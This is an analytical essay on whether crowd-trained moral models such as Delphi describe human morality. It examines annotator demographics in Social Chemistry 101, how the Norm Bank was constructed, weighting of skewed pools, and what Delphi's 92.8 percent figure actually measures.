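# Can models trained on crowd moral judgements describe human morality?

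## What it takes to describe human morality

Descriptive ethics is the empirical study of what people judge to be right or wrong. Psychologists, anthropologists and sociologists have long practised it with interviews, questionnaires and fieldwork. More recently, computer scientists have trained models to predict moral judgements from very large sets of examples supplied by paid crowd workers or online volunteers. Some have presented the result as a model of descriptive ethics. What would such a model have to get right to describe human morality, and not only the morality of the people who labelled its data?

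One of the best-known examples is Delphi, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. A user types in a short description of an act and gets back a short verdict. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi returned "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Most readers will probably agree with all three verdicts. So, presumably, would most of the annotators whose judgements Delphi was trained on, who were mainly educated, white crowd workers in the United States. The verdicts don't show whether a Jain monk or a reindeer herder would agree.

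### Two senses of "morality"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* explains that philosophers use the word "morality" in two broad senses. In the descriptive sense, it refers to a code of conduct that a society, group or individual actually endorses. In the normative sense, it refers to a code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. Normative ethics is the inquiry into what is actually right or wrong, or what people ought to do. For example, a survey could refute the descriptive claim that most Texans think it wrong to kill a bear to please a child. Whether it is wrong to do so is a normative question, and a survey could only measure how many people hold each view.

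Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the preprint that introduced Delphi, that they wanted only to describe human moral common sense, not to prescribe anything. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a system that gives verdicts is unavoidably normative, because "it's wrong" is already a statement about how things ought to be. They have a point about the form of the output, which lacks any preface such as "most of our annotators think that". But an output in normative form can still be a good or bad prediction of what people would answer, and the quality of the prediction is what matters for descriptive ethics. They also argue, more relevantly to description, that researchers in a descriptive study expect conflicting judgements and record them, whereas a model that returns one verdict per act has to pick a side.

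In the descriptive sense, "morality" can refer to the code of a society or the judgements of individuals. A society's morality can be defined as the most important code that the society endorses and its members accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition works tolerably for small, homogeneous societies but does not work for large ones, which may have no such code. Their members belong to religious and other groups whose rules conflict with one another and with whatever the wider society endorses. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality*, some scholars therefore use "morality" for the individual's sense of right and wrong and "ethics" for the standards of a community, although others reject the division.

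The choice affects what researchers should ask when they collect data. A woman may know that her town disapproves of divorce but see nothing wrong with it herself. Her answer is evidence about the town's code if a researcher asks what people around her think, and about her own judgement if the researcher asks what she thinks. An average over many individual judgements may not match any group's rule or any single person's view.

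### How a crowd-trained model is made

Annotators label a set of items, usually short texts such as "ignoring a phone call from a friend", with judgements like "wrong" or "acceptable". When several annotators judge the same item, developers commonly keep only the majority label, so a vote of five to nothing and a vote of three to two are recorded the same way. For one set of difficult queries that members of the public had typed into Delphi, Jiang and colleagues collected five judgements per item and kept the majority label, but they also reported results separately for the items on which all five annotators agreed and those on which they split.

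Training usually starts from a language model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text. Given an item, the model assigns a probability to each possible label. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, over and over, so that the recorded label gets more of the probability. Write *s*ₙ for the *n*th situation in the dataset and *j*ₙ for the judgement on record for it. Talat and colleagues presume that Delphi's training, like most training of this sort, looks for the model *p* that makes this sum as large as possible:

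Σₙ log *p*(*j*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

The formula does not refer to right or wrong, or to anyone outside the dataset. They therefore conclude that the most one can reasonably expect from such a model is about the same distribution of judgements as a poll of the population the data came from.

A model trained on majority labels can miss how much people disagree. Suppose 60 percent of a large panel calls each act of a certain kind wrong. The majority label will then be "wrong" nearly every time, and the model that fits those labels best will predict "wrong" with near certainty. It will have learned how the majority votes, but not that 40 percent of the panel disagreed.

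To check that a model has done more than memorise, developers set some items aside before training and measure held-out accuracy, the share of those items on which the model gives the recorded label. Delphi's training collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, has about 1.7 million judgements. Jiang and colleagues used roughly 1.39 million for training and kept 140,540 for the final test. They report that Delphi matched the recorded label on 92.8 percent of unseen examples. This is good evidence that the model generalises to new items from the same sources, but the same kinds of annotators labelled both the training and held-out items, so the result does not show whether the model matches anyone else's judgements.

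### Correlation, agreement and reliability

Accuracy suits labels such as "wrong" and "acceptable". Where people give ratings on a scale, researchers more often report Pearson's *r*, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If *x* stands for people's average rating of each act and *y* for the model's rating, then

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² · Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

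where x̄ and ȳ are the two means. The value is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they show no linear trend. Two of its properties matter for moral data. It ignores the overall level: if people rate the wrongness of four acts at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them at 3, 4, 5 and 6, then *r* is a perfect 1, even though the model is harsher than people on every act. It also depends heavily on which acts are on the list. Almost any model will get a high *r* on a list that runs from murder to holding a door open, and a much lower one on a list of acts that people find about equally bad.

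Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which annotators give the same labels. The raw percentage of matching labels can mislead because some matches happen by chance. If 90 percent of all labels in a dataset are "acceptable", two annotators who label at random in those proportions will still agree on 82 percent of the items. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by taking 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On moral questions, a low alpha may just as easily come from careful annotators who disagree as from careless work or unclear instructions, which are the causes engineers tend to assume.

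Reliability measures how closely an average would repeat if one asked other people from the same group. Researchers often estimate it by splitting the respondents into two halves at random and checking how well the averages of the two halves match. Averages can be highly reliable even when individuals agree very little. If 60 percent of a population considers an act wrong, a survey of a thousand people will usually land within about three points of 60, yet two people picked at random will agree about the act only 52 percent of the time. Reliability also limits how well any model can appear to do. If it is 0.81, even a model that predicted the population's true averages exactly would correlate with the measured ones at only about 0.9.

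### Rawls's procedure

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls proposed collecting moral judgements and looking for the pattern in them. Delphi's makers cite him as their forerunner. Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between people's competing interests, and he compared the task to the study of inductive logic. Logicians examine the inferences that careful people accept and try to state the rules behind them, and Rawls wanted to do the same for moral decisions.

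Rawls began by defining who counts as a competent moral judge. Such a judge needs only normal intelligence, but must know the facts of the case and what an average person knows about the world. The judge must be reasonable, which includes following the evidence, looking for reasons on each side, being willing to reconsider, and allowing for personal prejudice. The judge must also understand the interests at stake, from experience or by imagination, and weigh each as if it were the judge's own. Rawls did not define competence by what a person decides in particular cases. That would have made his argument circular, because he wanted to support moral principles by showing that they match the decisions competent judges already make. He also refused to define competence by race, class or group membership, a practice he regarded as the mark of an ideology.

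Only the considered judgements of these judges are of interest. Rawls required that the judge have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, that the decision follow a careful inquiry into the facts, and that the people concerned have a fair chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain of the verdict, and must not have reached it by deliberately applying an ethical principle. The case must be an actual conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one, and preferably of a familiar sort. Finally, the judgement must be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have mostly decided similar cases the same way. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest cannot make up their minds, none of those judgements counts.

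The last step is to find principles that account for the considered judgements. Rawls called such a set of principles an explication. Any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently must reach the same verdict in each case as the judges reached without them. The principles should be few, general, and simple enough for an ordinary person to understand and use. People can also use them to correct the judgements they came from. Rawls observed that people often blame someone for a trait that person could not have avoided having, then withdraw the blame when they see that it conflicts with a principle they accept.

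Rawls selected his judges for competence and did not sample a population. He did not need a sample because he was looking for principles that could justify decisions, not surveying opinion. His stability condition excludes cases on which competent people disagree, whereas a descriptive study would include those cases among its findings. He granted that moral codes vary by place and period, but thought this was not decisive because he was looking for what stays constant in the considered judgements of competent judges.

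A typical crowd dataset departs from this procedure at nearly every step. The annotators read a line or two of text instead of inquiring into a case, and nobody checks them for impartiality or sympathetic understanding. Training then produces a network of numerical weights, which no competent judge could apply. Crowd data may still be useful for describing human morality, but Rawls's argument cannot be used to justify a crowd-trained model as a description of it.

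### Whose judgements

Like any survey, a descriptive study should say whose judgements it describes and sample those people. Behavioural science has often failed to do this. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called the standard research participant WEIRD, meaning from a Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic society. They cite a count of participants in leading journals of six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, in which 68 percent came from the United States and 96 percent from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12 percent of the world's people. They argue that it is safe to generalise from a narrow sample if independent evidence shows that people vary little in the matter being studied or, failing that, if the sample is near the middle of the human range. Their review found that WEIRD participants are often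 at the edge of that range. On moral reasoning, they point to a 1985 meta-analysis of data from 27 countries, which found reasoning from abstract principles of justice and individual rights in every urban Western sample and in no small-scale society. This does not directly show that a model trained on American labels would be wrong about judgements elsewhere, because people who justify their verdicts differently may still give the same label. Henrich and colleagues expect humans everywhere to share a great deal, but they argue that nobody can tell from samples like these which findings are shared.

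### Three claims and five tests

People who build or cite crowd-trained models make claims of different strengths about them, sometimes in the same paper. The weakest, the pool claim, is that the model reproduces the judgements of its annotator pool, meaning everyone whose judgements make up the dataset. The stronger population claim is that the model describes the morality of a named group, such as adults in the United States. The humanity claim is that the model describes human morality. Delphi's makers have used wording that fits more than one of these claims. Jiang and colleagues present the Norm Bank as "representative of people's morality and ethics" in the preprint, but as representative of "particular participants' moral judgements" in the journal article, which is much easier to defend.

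Five tests help to tell which claim the evidence for a given model supports.

1. *Sampling.* The researchers name a target population, the people whose morality the model is supposed to describe, and draw their annotators from it so that its various parts carry their proper weight.
2. *Elicitation.* The questions draw out people's own moral judgements.
3. *Spread.* The model captures how far judgements differ, as well as their average or majority.
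4. *Transfer.* The model predicts judgements about new kinds of situation, and the judgements of populations that supplied none of its training data.
5. *Considerations.* The model's verdicts depend on the same features of a situation that move people, such as who gets hurt and whether anyone meant it.

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same group of people gives a more precise estimate of what that group thinks, but it does not help a dataset pass the sampling test.

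The elicitation test is easier to fail than it looks. In one evaluation of Delphi, Jiang and colleagues asked crowd workers whether the model's judgements were plausible, but a person can find "it's rude" a plausible thing to say about an act without thinking the act rude. The items may also invite judgements that are not moral ones. Talat and colleagues give the example of drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy, which Delphi judged with "it's bad". They add that the answer to "should I do my homework?" depends on whether the person asking has in mind desires, goals or rules, and that the question is ethical only if they mean rules. Jiang and colleagues defend collecting a broad range of judgements on the ground that, according to recent work in moral psychology, no coherent line separates moral norms from social conventions. Psychologists still dispute that claim. It may justify including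 table manners, but it does little to justify including the soy milk example, where the problem is that the drink will make the person ill.

People may also judge a written description differently from how they would judge the same situation in life. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read them than when they had to act in a virtual-reality simulation. If that result holds widely, a dataset of written items describes how people judge written items, and researchers need further evidence to connect those judgements with the rest of moral life.

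The pool claim requires the least evidence. Accurate predictions on new situations labelled by the same pool are enough to show that a model reproduces the pool's majority verdicts. If the claim is about the whole pool and not just its majority, the model must also pass the spread test. Calling the labels moral judgements requires the elicitation test as well. Sampling doesn't matter for this claim, because the model is only supposed to reproduce the pool.

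The population claim requires sampling, elicitation, spread, and transfer to new situations. Spread matters because a large society may have no single moral code, and a model that returns one verdict per act then leaves out differences within the population. The model doesn't have to cover differences between cultures unless the population contains several, so a model of American morality can leave out Japan.

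The humanity claim requires all of this with humankind as the target population, and it also requires the model to transfer to new populations. A model could transfer in two ways. If people everywhere judge acts in much the same way, a model trained on one society would work for others unchanged. If judgements instead differ between societies in regular ways, a model that takes facts about a society as input might learn those regularities. Which is more promising depends on how much moral judgement varies, and for which acts.

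### Whether prediction is enough

Researchers can also apply the considerations test to the humanity claim by changing one feature of a situation at a time, as in the three queries about the bear, and comparing the shift in the model's verdict with the shift in people's. But someone may reasonably deny that a descriptive model has to pass this test. They could argue that descriptive ethics is about what people judge, so a model that gets this right has described it, whatever goes on inside the model. A tide table describes the tides at a harbour well without containing anything about gravity. Rawls also left causes aside, and said expressly that an explication was not a theory of why judges judge as they do.

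The objection reflects a difference between two aims that statisticians know well, explaining and predicting. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers often conflate the two and wrongly assume that a model which explains well must also predict well. The aims can even conflict. According to *Predictive Non-equilibrium Social Science* (2013), researchers who want to explain try to make the model as faithful as possible to the process behind the data. Those who want to predict try to keep the total error small, including the error that comes from estimating a complicated model from noisy data, and may do better with a model whose form is known to be wrong. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) says that psychologists mostly analyse data to explain, while researchers in natural language processing mostly do so to predict. Crowd-trained moral models take their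 subject from psychology and their methods from natural language processing, which may be one reason their makers and critics so often seem to be arguing about different things.

The case for keeping the considerations test rests on situations that nobody has tried yet. Suppose a model had learned that acts described with the words "to save" usually get the label "okay". It would do well on killing a bear to save a child, and on most of a held-out set in which people mention saving only when something important is at stake. It would fail on killing a bear to save a parking space. A tide table can leave out gravity because next year's tides resemble last year's. New moral situations may not resemble old ones, and no finite set of test items covers them, so evidence that a model responds to what people respond to is one of the few grounds for trusting it beyond the items already tried. Someone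 who rejects the test needs much stronger evidence of transfer, from situations chosen so that the usual wording is no longer a guide to the morally important facts. Only someone who takes morality, in the descriptive sense, to be a body of verdicts can reject the test. If morality is a code, a description also has to capture the distinctions the code draws.

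## Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of norms written by 137 crowd workers

Social Chemistry 101 is a collection of everyday social and moral rules that Maxwell Forbes, Jena Hwang and colleagues released in 2020. They paid 137 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to write rules such as "It's rude to hang up on someone" and to label them by answering questions about them. The workers wrote about 292,000 rules in response to 104,000 short descriptions of situations, and supplied 365,000 sets of labels. The collection later became one of the sources for Delphi's Norm Bank.

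### From a post to a label

The situations came from four sources. Two are Reddit forums: r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, and r/confessions, where people admit to things they have done. The other two are Dear Abby, an American advice column, and ROCStories, a corpus of five-sentence stories about everyday life.

A copy of the data on the hosting site Hugging Face, under the misspelt title *social chemestry 101*, makes it possible to follow a single situation. One Reddit user posted about "saying no to being a bridesmaid at a friend's wedding". A worker read that line and wrote the rule that people are expected to take part in the big events in their friends' lives if asked. A second worker then answered a set of questions about the rule, including these:

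| Question | Answer for the bridesmaid rule | What the answer is about |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of rule is it? | A social norm | The rule |
| Which moral concern does it involve? | Loyalty and betrayal | The rule |
| How does the rule judge the action? | 0, on a scale from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good) | The rule |
| How many people would agree with the rule? | 75 to 90 percent | Other people |
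| How much social pressure is there to do it? | 2, the strongest pressure in favour | The surrounding culture |
| Is the action legal? | Yes | The law |
| Did the poster do it? | Explicitly not | The situation |

The rule is much more general than the situation and sometimes leaves out details that matter. Another poster described cheating on an abusive girlfriend. The worker wrote that one is expected not to cheat on a partner, and the labeller guessed that nearly everyone would agree. They may both be right about the rule, but it leaves out the abuse, which makes the case hard, and the labels don't show what either worker thought of the poster.

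### Whose judgement the labels record

Forbes and colleagues asked the workers to write their rules as if for a five-year-old. This is a sensible way to get people to spell out what they normally take for granted, but it also favours simple, widely accepted rules, because adults tell small children not to lie and leave the exceptions for later. Workers still had to choose which rule to state and whether to call the action rude, wrong or fine, so their own morality could affect this step more than any other.

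Labellers had less freedom, because when they labelled how good or bad an action was, they had to record the judgement expressed in the rule, not their own. In response to a post about refusing a pregnancy test, one worker wrote that you shouldn't refuse one if it's offered to you. The labeller recorded refusing as bad, then guessed that only 5 to 25 percent of people would agree with the rule. The labeller may well have disagreed with it too. A model trained on the "bad" label learns that refusing the test is bad, although one person wrote the rule and the only other person who looked at it expected most people to disagree.

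The question about agreement asks workers to predict how many people agree with a rule. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) lists the five possible answers as less than 1 percent, 5 to 25 percent, 50 percent, 75 to 90 percent and more than 90 percent. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) shows how five workers answered for the rule "It's okay to have abortion". Three called the rule controversial, one called it a common belief and one thought that people occasionally believe it. The workers could have given these same answers if all five personally supported abortion or if all five opposed it. Galarnyk and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how many others share their opinions, so a prediction slightly reflects the worker's own view, but not enough to infer that view from one answer.

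So none of the labels directly records what the labeller thinks right or wrong, and as evidence about individual moral judgements they largely fail the elicitation test. They could still help describe a society's code. For that purpose the workers would serve as informants about American norms, and their guesses about agreement would be the right data to collect. But a researcher who uses the labels this way has to show that the workers are right about what other Americans think, and the dataset includes no such check. One way to do it would be to ask a proper sample of Americans whether they agree with the rules.

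Many of the rules are not moral rules. In the first hundred rows of the Hugging Face copy, labellers put about a third of the rules under morality or ethics, alone or together with another category. They classed most of the others as social norms or advice, including a rule that it's good to keep your online accounts secure. A researcher who wants only the moral rules can use these categories to pick them out, but the selection depends on what one or two workers took "morality" to mean.

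### The workers

Of the 137 workers, 89 percent were white, 44 percent had a bachelor's degree, and all but about eight (94 percent) had lived in the United States for ten years or more. According to Wan and colleagues, who got the demographic records from Forbes, 55 percent were women, 7 percent (about ten people) were Black, and 39 percent were in their thirties, the largest age group.

Forbes and colleagues acknowledged the limit, and described the norms in the dataset as those of English-speaking North America. This description is slightly too broad, because all the annotators lived in the United States, as Galarnyk and colleagues note. The workers had also signed up to a website and chosen this task, so they were not a statistical sample of the country.

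Percentages of workers also don't show how much each worker did. Twenty-five workers wrote the rules in those first hundred rows, and one of them, worker 42, wrote 22. These rows all come from r/AmItheAsshole and may not be typical of the rest. But a group's influence on a trained model depends on its share of the labels, which can be quite different from its share of the workers when a few people do much of the labelling.

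### Fifty workers on each of 400 rules

Dividing 365,000 sets of labels by 292,000 rules gives 1.25 per rule, so most rules had only one labeller and couldn't show disagreement. The exception is a set of 400 rules, a hundred from each source, that Forbes and colleagues gave to 50 workers each to test whether the workers' backgrounds made a difference. Agreement varied with gender, education, household size, urban residence and the politics of the worker's state, but the coefficients were small. Age and class showed no effect.

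This is somewhat reassuring, because large coefficients would have cast doubt even on claims about white American crowd workers. But only 100 people supplied the 20,000 sets of labels, so the labels provide less evidence about backgrounds than it might seem. Galarnyk and colleagues report that eleven of them were aged 50 or over, and none was older than 69. Two gave their race as Black and two as Asian. The finding about age therefore provides little evidence about older people, and the data could have revealed a difference between Black and white Americans only if it were enormous.

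Galarnyk and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the workers' guesses about agreement on these rules. It was −0.032, about what random answers would produce. But alpha can be this low even when workers give similar answers. One of the 400 rules is that making dinner is economical compared with eating out. Of 22 workers whose answers are easy to inspect, 15 guessed that 75 to 90 percent of people would agree, and the other seven chose the highest option. The same two answers account for more than four fifths of the first hundred rows of the main dataset. When nearly every rule gets nearly the same answers, the disagreement expected by chance is small, so modest differences between workers are enough to bring alpha down to zero.

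The dinner rule also shows that labels can differ for reasons unrelated to morality. When asked how the rule judges the action, twelve of the 22 chose neutral, eight chose good and one chose bad, while one did not treat the rule as being about an action. They presumably disagree about whether "economical" is praise rather than about the ethics of cooking.

Wan and colleagues looked for the influence of background in another way, by training a language model to predict how much the five labellers of a rule would disagree. Given only the text of the rule, the model had a mean squared error of 0.056. Adding the demographics of all five labellers raised the error to 0.065 or more, depending on the format. Adding one labeller's demographics at a time lowered it to 0.009, and they conclude that demographics help. But this version also repeats each rule once per labeller, which they acknowledge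 may act as oversampling. The same demographics did not help without the repetition, so it is doubtful how much of the improvement they explain.

They then ran the trained model on 140 invented annotators, one for every combination of four genders, seven ethnicities and five age ranges. For most rules, the predicted disagreement stayed close to the level in the data, which they take as a sign that the disagreement comes from the text and not from the choice of annotators. The predictions for rare combinations are extrapolations. If the pool had few or no Native Hawaiians over 60, the model had little or no data on how they answer, and its predictions for them will tend to resemble those for everyone else.

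The same difficulty affects any test on workers from a single country. A regression can estimate the effect of a characteristic only if that characteristic varies in the data. Country of residence did not vary, so the results would have looked the same whether its effect was zero or huge. Small differences between urban and rural Americans are compatible with large differences between Americans and Indonesians, or with none.

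### The arithmetic of a lopsided pool

An invented example shows how the make-up of a pool affects an average. Suppose that 90 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B approve of some act. In a population split evenly between the groups, 60 percent approve. If 94 percent of the annotator pool belongs to A, the pool's approval is

0.94 × 90 + 0.06 × 30 = 86.4 percent

The majority label is "acceptable" in both the pool and the population, so a developer who keeps only majority labels would not notice that their approval rates differ. If only 5 percent of B approved, approval would be 47.5 percent in the population and 84.9 percent in the pool, and the pool's majority label would also be wrong.

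The standard correction in survey research is to weight each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Here each member of A gets a weight of 0.5/0.94, or about 0.53, and each member of B gets 0.5/0.06, or about 8.33. The two groups then count equally, and the estimate is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 percent, the correct figure for the population.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether this works for training data. They used 3,000 tweets and simulated two equally common types of annotator, one more likely to call a tweet offensive. A balanced dataset had six annotations from each type per tweet. A lopsided dataset had six from the less likely type and three from the other, and a repaired dataset duplicated those three. They trained a language model on each dataset and measured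 how far its predicted probabilities were from the true share of annotators who found a tweet offensive. The lopsided data made this gap larger, especially when the two types differed more. The repaired data did about as well as the balanced data. For hate speech, which was much rarer, the repair did not help across the full set of tweets, but it did help on those that divided annotators most evenly.

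The more important result for moral models is that the standard accuracy score for offensive language hardly differed between the datasets. Eckman and colleagues explain that a score based on yes-or-no predictions is less sensitive to such biases than one based on probabilities. A developer who checks only held-out accuracy could therefore train on a badly skewed pool without noticing.

Their simulation favours the method, as they acknowledge, because the types were the only source of difference, the researchers knew who belonged to which type, and the annotators of the scarcer type were typical of it. Each of these assumptions can fail with real annotators. Suppose the pool in the invented example has 100 people, six of them from B. Each of the six then moves the weighted estimate by more than eight points. About one time in eight, none of them will approve of the act, and the estimate will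 be about 45 percent. If four of them approve, it will be about 78 percent. By a common rule of thumb for weighted samples, the estimate from these 100 people is about as precise as one from 23 people drawn at random from the population.

Recruiting more people from B would fix that only if they judge as the rest of B does. If 70 percent of the crowd workers in B approve of the act, the weighted estimate settles at 80 percent however many of them take part. This is a concern when researchers recruit foreign annotators from inside the United States. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) describes a collection of rules of thumb from American, Indian, Iranian and Chinese annotators. About 78 percent of the Indian group, 88 percent of the Iranian group and half of the Chinese group lived in the United States. They may know the norms of both countries well, but people who emigrate probably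 differ from those who stay, and years abroad may change how they judge.

Weighting has removed only part of the error in surveys of volunteers. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018), Pew Research Center tried a range of adjustments on online samples of up to 8,000 people and compared the results with 24 known benchmarks. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting and about 6 with the best method, a reduction of only about 30 percent. Pew Research Center also cites two earlier studies in which weighting by demographics often helped very little and sometimes made matters worse. The benchmarks were not moral judgements, and the error for those could be larger or smaller. But crowd workers are volunteers too, and nobody knows which characteristics the weights would need to include for a question such as whether one may turn down a bridesmaid's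 duties.

When B is missing altogether, its weight is 0.5 divided by zero, and there are no judgements to apply it to. The pool shows 90 percent approval, but the population's approval could be anywhere from 45 percent (if nobody in B approves) to 95 percent (if everybody does). Social Chemistry 101 has the same problem because none of its workers live outside the United States. Weighting could make the dataset describe Americans somewhat better, but researchers would need the workers' demographic records, which the public release leaves out. Describing people elsewhere requires asking them, as researchers later did with a set of these items in 87 countries.

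## Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgements

Delphi learned mostly from the rules that 137 workers wrote for Social Chemistry 101. Its developers turned those rules into questions and answers, added material from four smaller datasets, and trained a large language model on the combined collection, the Norm Bank. Over three write-ups, they have described the model more and more modestly, although its training data always came from the same five sources.

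### How the claim narrowed

In October 2021 the developers posted the first version of their preprint under the title *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*. It called Delphi "the first unified model of descriptive ethics", a phrase that Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) quote and dispute in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. The developers acknowledged that the judgements came mainly from English-speaking cultures in the United States, but called them diverse because they had collected them "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background". In their first reply, Talat and colleagues objected that the preprint offered no evidence that the workers differed in these ways. They were right, because recruiting people regardless of age doesn't ensure a range of ages.

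The revised preprint of July 2022, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, no longer has the phrase. Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as the first large-scale computational model of morality to follow a largely "bottom-up, descriptive" framework, meaning it learns from examples of people's judgements instead of starting from principles. They still wanted "a descriptive model of human moral commonsense", so the claim to describe humanity remained, at least as an aim. But in discussing limitations, they wrote that Delphi mainly reflects the moral expectations of the United States in this century.

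In the 2025 journal article, Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a system "trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants". They now called it "one of the first" of its kind and said it reflected only a subset of the American population. Their 2022 claim that Delphi predicted "the correct judgment" 92.8 percent of the time became a claim that its predictions matched crowd workers' labels 92.8 percent of the time.

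If "US participants" means the people who supplied the labels, this is the pool claim. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean Americans in general. That would be a population claim, and the developers would have needed a sample of Americans to support it. They had no direct access to the original annotators and could only repeat the demographic details that the makers of the source datasets had published.

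### Five or six entries from each item

The Norm Bank has 1,670,620 entries, about 87 percent of them from Social Chemistry 101. Moral Stories, the next largest source, contains short stories in which a character follows or breaks a rule. Social Bias Frames consists of social media posts that workers marked as offensive or harmless, and ETHICS supplied short scenarios written to avoid divisive cases. The fifth source, Scruples, supplied about 28,000 comparisons between two acts. The developers counted these in the total but left them out of their main analysis.

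Most entries in the Norm Bank are rewordings of other entries. For example, one worker read a post by someone annoyed at a spontaneous change of plans, and wrote that it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason. The Norm Bank contains the act by itself, the act as a question, and both of these with the situation attached, all with the answer "It's okay".

The developers also turned the rules into statements for the model to accept or reject. A program took a rule such as "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" and made an opposite version by replacing "okay" with "wrong". The rule determines the right answers, "Yes, it's ok" to the original and "No, it's ok" to the opposite, so no person had to supply them.

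Jiang and colleagues list the templates and the number of entries from each source, so it is possible to work backwards to the number of original items:

| Source | Entries | Versions per item | Original items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101, acts to judge | 971,620 | 4 | 242,905 |
| Social Chemistry 101, statements to accept or reject | 477,514 | 2 | 238,757 |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 6 | 24,000 |
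| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | 2 | 14,121 |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | 2 | 10,474 |

Every count divides exactly, which suggests that each item went through all of its templates. The first two rows presumably draw on much the same rules. If so, the four main sources contain about 290,000 different items, and the Norm Bank has between five and six entries for each. Even these items are not independent, because workers wrote several rules about the same situation and the stories in Moral Stories start from Social Chemistry rules.

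Rewording is a sensible way to train a model because it teaches the model that "yelling at a coworker" and "should I yell at my coworker?" call for the same judgement. But it adds no information about what people think, so treating the Norm Bank as a survey of 1.7 million answers overstates the evidence more than fivefold.

The developers probably kept all the templated versions of an item together when they split the data. If one version had gone into the training data and another into the test data, the test of the model would have been spoiled. The training, validation and test counts for each source also divide exactly by the number of versions, as they would if the versions had been kept together.

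More seriously, conversion changed what some labels mean. When the developers added a situation to an act, they kept the label for the general rule, so an entry about cheating on an abusive girlfriend would get the label for cheating in general. For Moral Stories, workers wrote one action that followed a given rule and one that broke it, and the developers labelled the first good and the second bad. The labels therefore record which kind of action the writer was told to write. For Social Bias Frames, workers judged whether a post was offensive or lewd, and the developers turned this into a judgement about posting it. Many people think a crude joke can be offensive without being wrong to tell, but the converted label cannot represent that opinion.

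The yes-or-no statements have a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues say the model's task here is to predict whether "general society" agrees with a statement. But the recorded answer comes from a rule that one worker wrote, on the assumption that society agrees with it. Social Chemistry 101 contains rules that its own labellers expected most people to reject, such as the one against refusing a pregnancy test, and these would still produce the answer "yes".

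### Training the model

The developers started from T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers. A team that included several of them had already trained it further on six sets of questions about everyday common sense, such as how physical objects behave and why people act as they do. That team named the result Unicorn, and the developers trained Unicorn on the Norm Bank to make Delphi. Given a description of an act, Delphi learned to produce both a class (good, bad or discretionary, meaning up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". The developers allowed up to 400,000 rounds of adjustment of 16 entries each. Four passes through the data took about three days.

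In the 2022 preprint, Jiang and colleagues report that a version trained directly from T5-11B, without the common-sense training, did almost as well. The amount of moral data also mattered less than one might expect. When they trained a smaller T5 model on a thousandth of the data, about 1,400 entries, its accuracy was 86.9 percent. Training on all the data raised this to 93.2 percent.

Delphi must therefore have learned most of what it needed before it saw more than a small fraction of the Norm Bank, presumably from the text that Google used to train T5. This complicates even the claim about the annotator pool. Training on the Norm Bank pulls Delphi's verdicts towards the annotators' labels on acts that resemble their items, but its verdicts on other acts may depend more on web pages by unknown authors. Delphi called greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude"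 in Vietnam, although the developers had given it no specific training on other cultures.

### What the 92.8 percent measures

The detailed results in the 2022 preprint show that Delphi's 92.8 percent is the average rate at which crowd workers found its written answers plausible. Jiang and colleagues had three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge each answer and took the majority vote. The workers accepted 91.2 percent of the answers about acts and 94.3 percent of the answers to yes-or-no statements, which average to 92.8 percent (92.75 before rounding). In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues incorrectly describe the figure as the share of unseen examples on which Delphi matched the recorded label.

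The developers also measured how often the predicted class matched the record. These are the figures from the 2022 preprint, in percent:

| Measure | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | GPT-3 with no examples | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts: matches good, discretionary or bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| Acts: matches bad or not bad | 93.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 | 66.1 |
| Acts: workers find the answer plausible | 91.2 | 83.9 | | |
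| Statements: matches yes or no | 98.0 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 50.0 |
| Statements: workers find the answer plausible | 94.3 | 81.6 | | |

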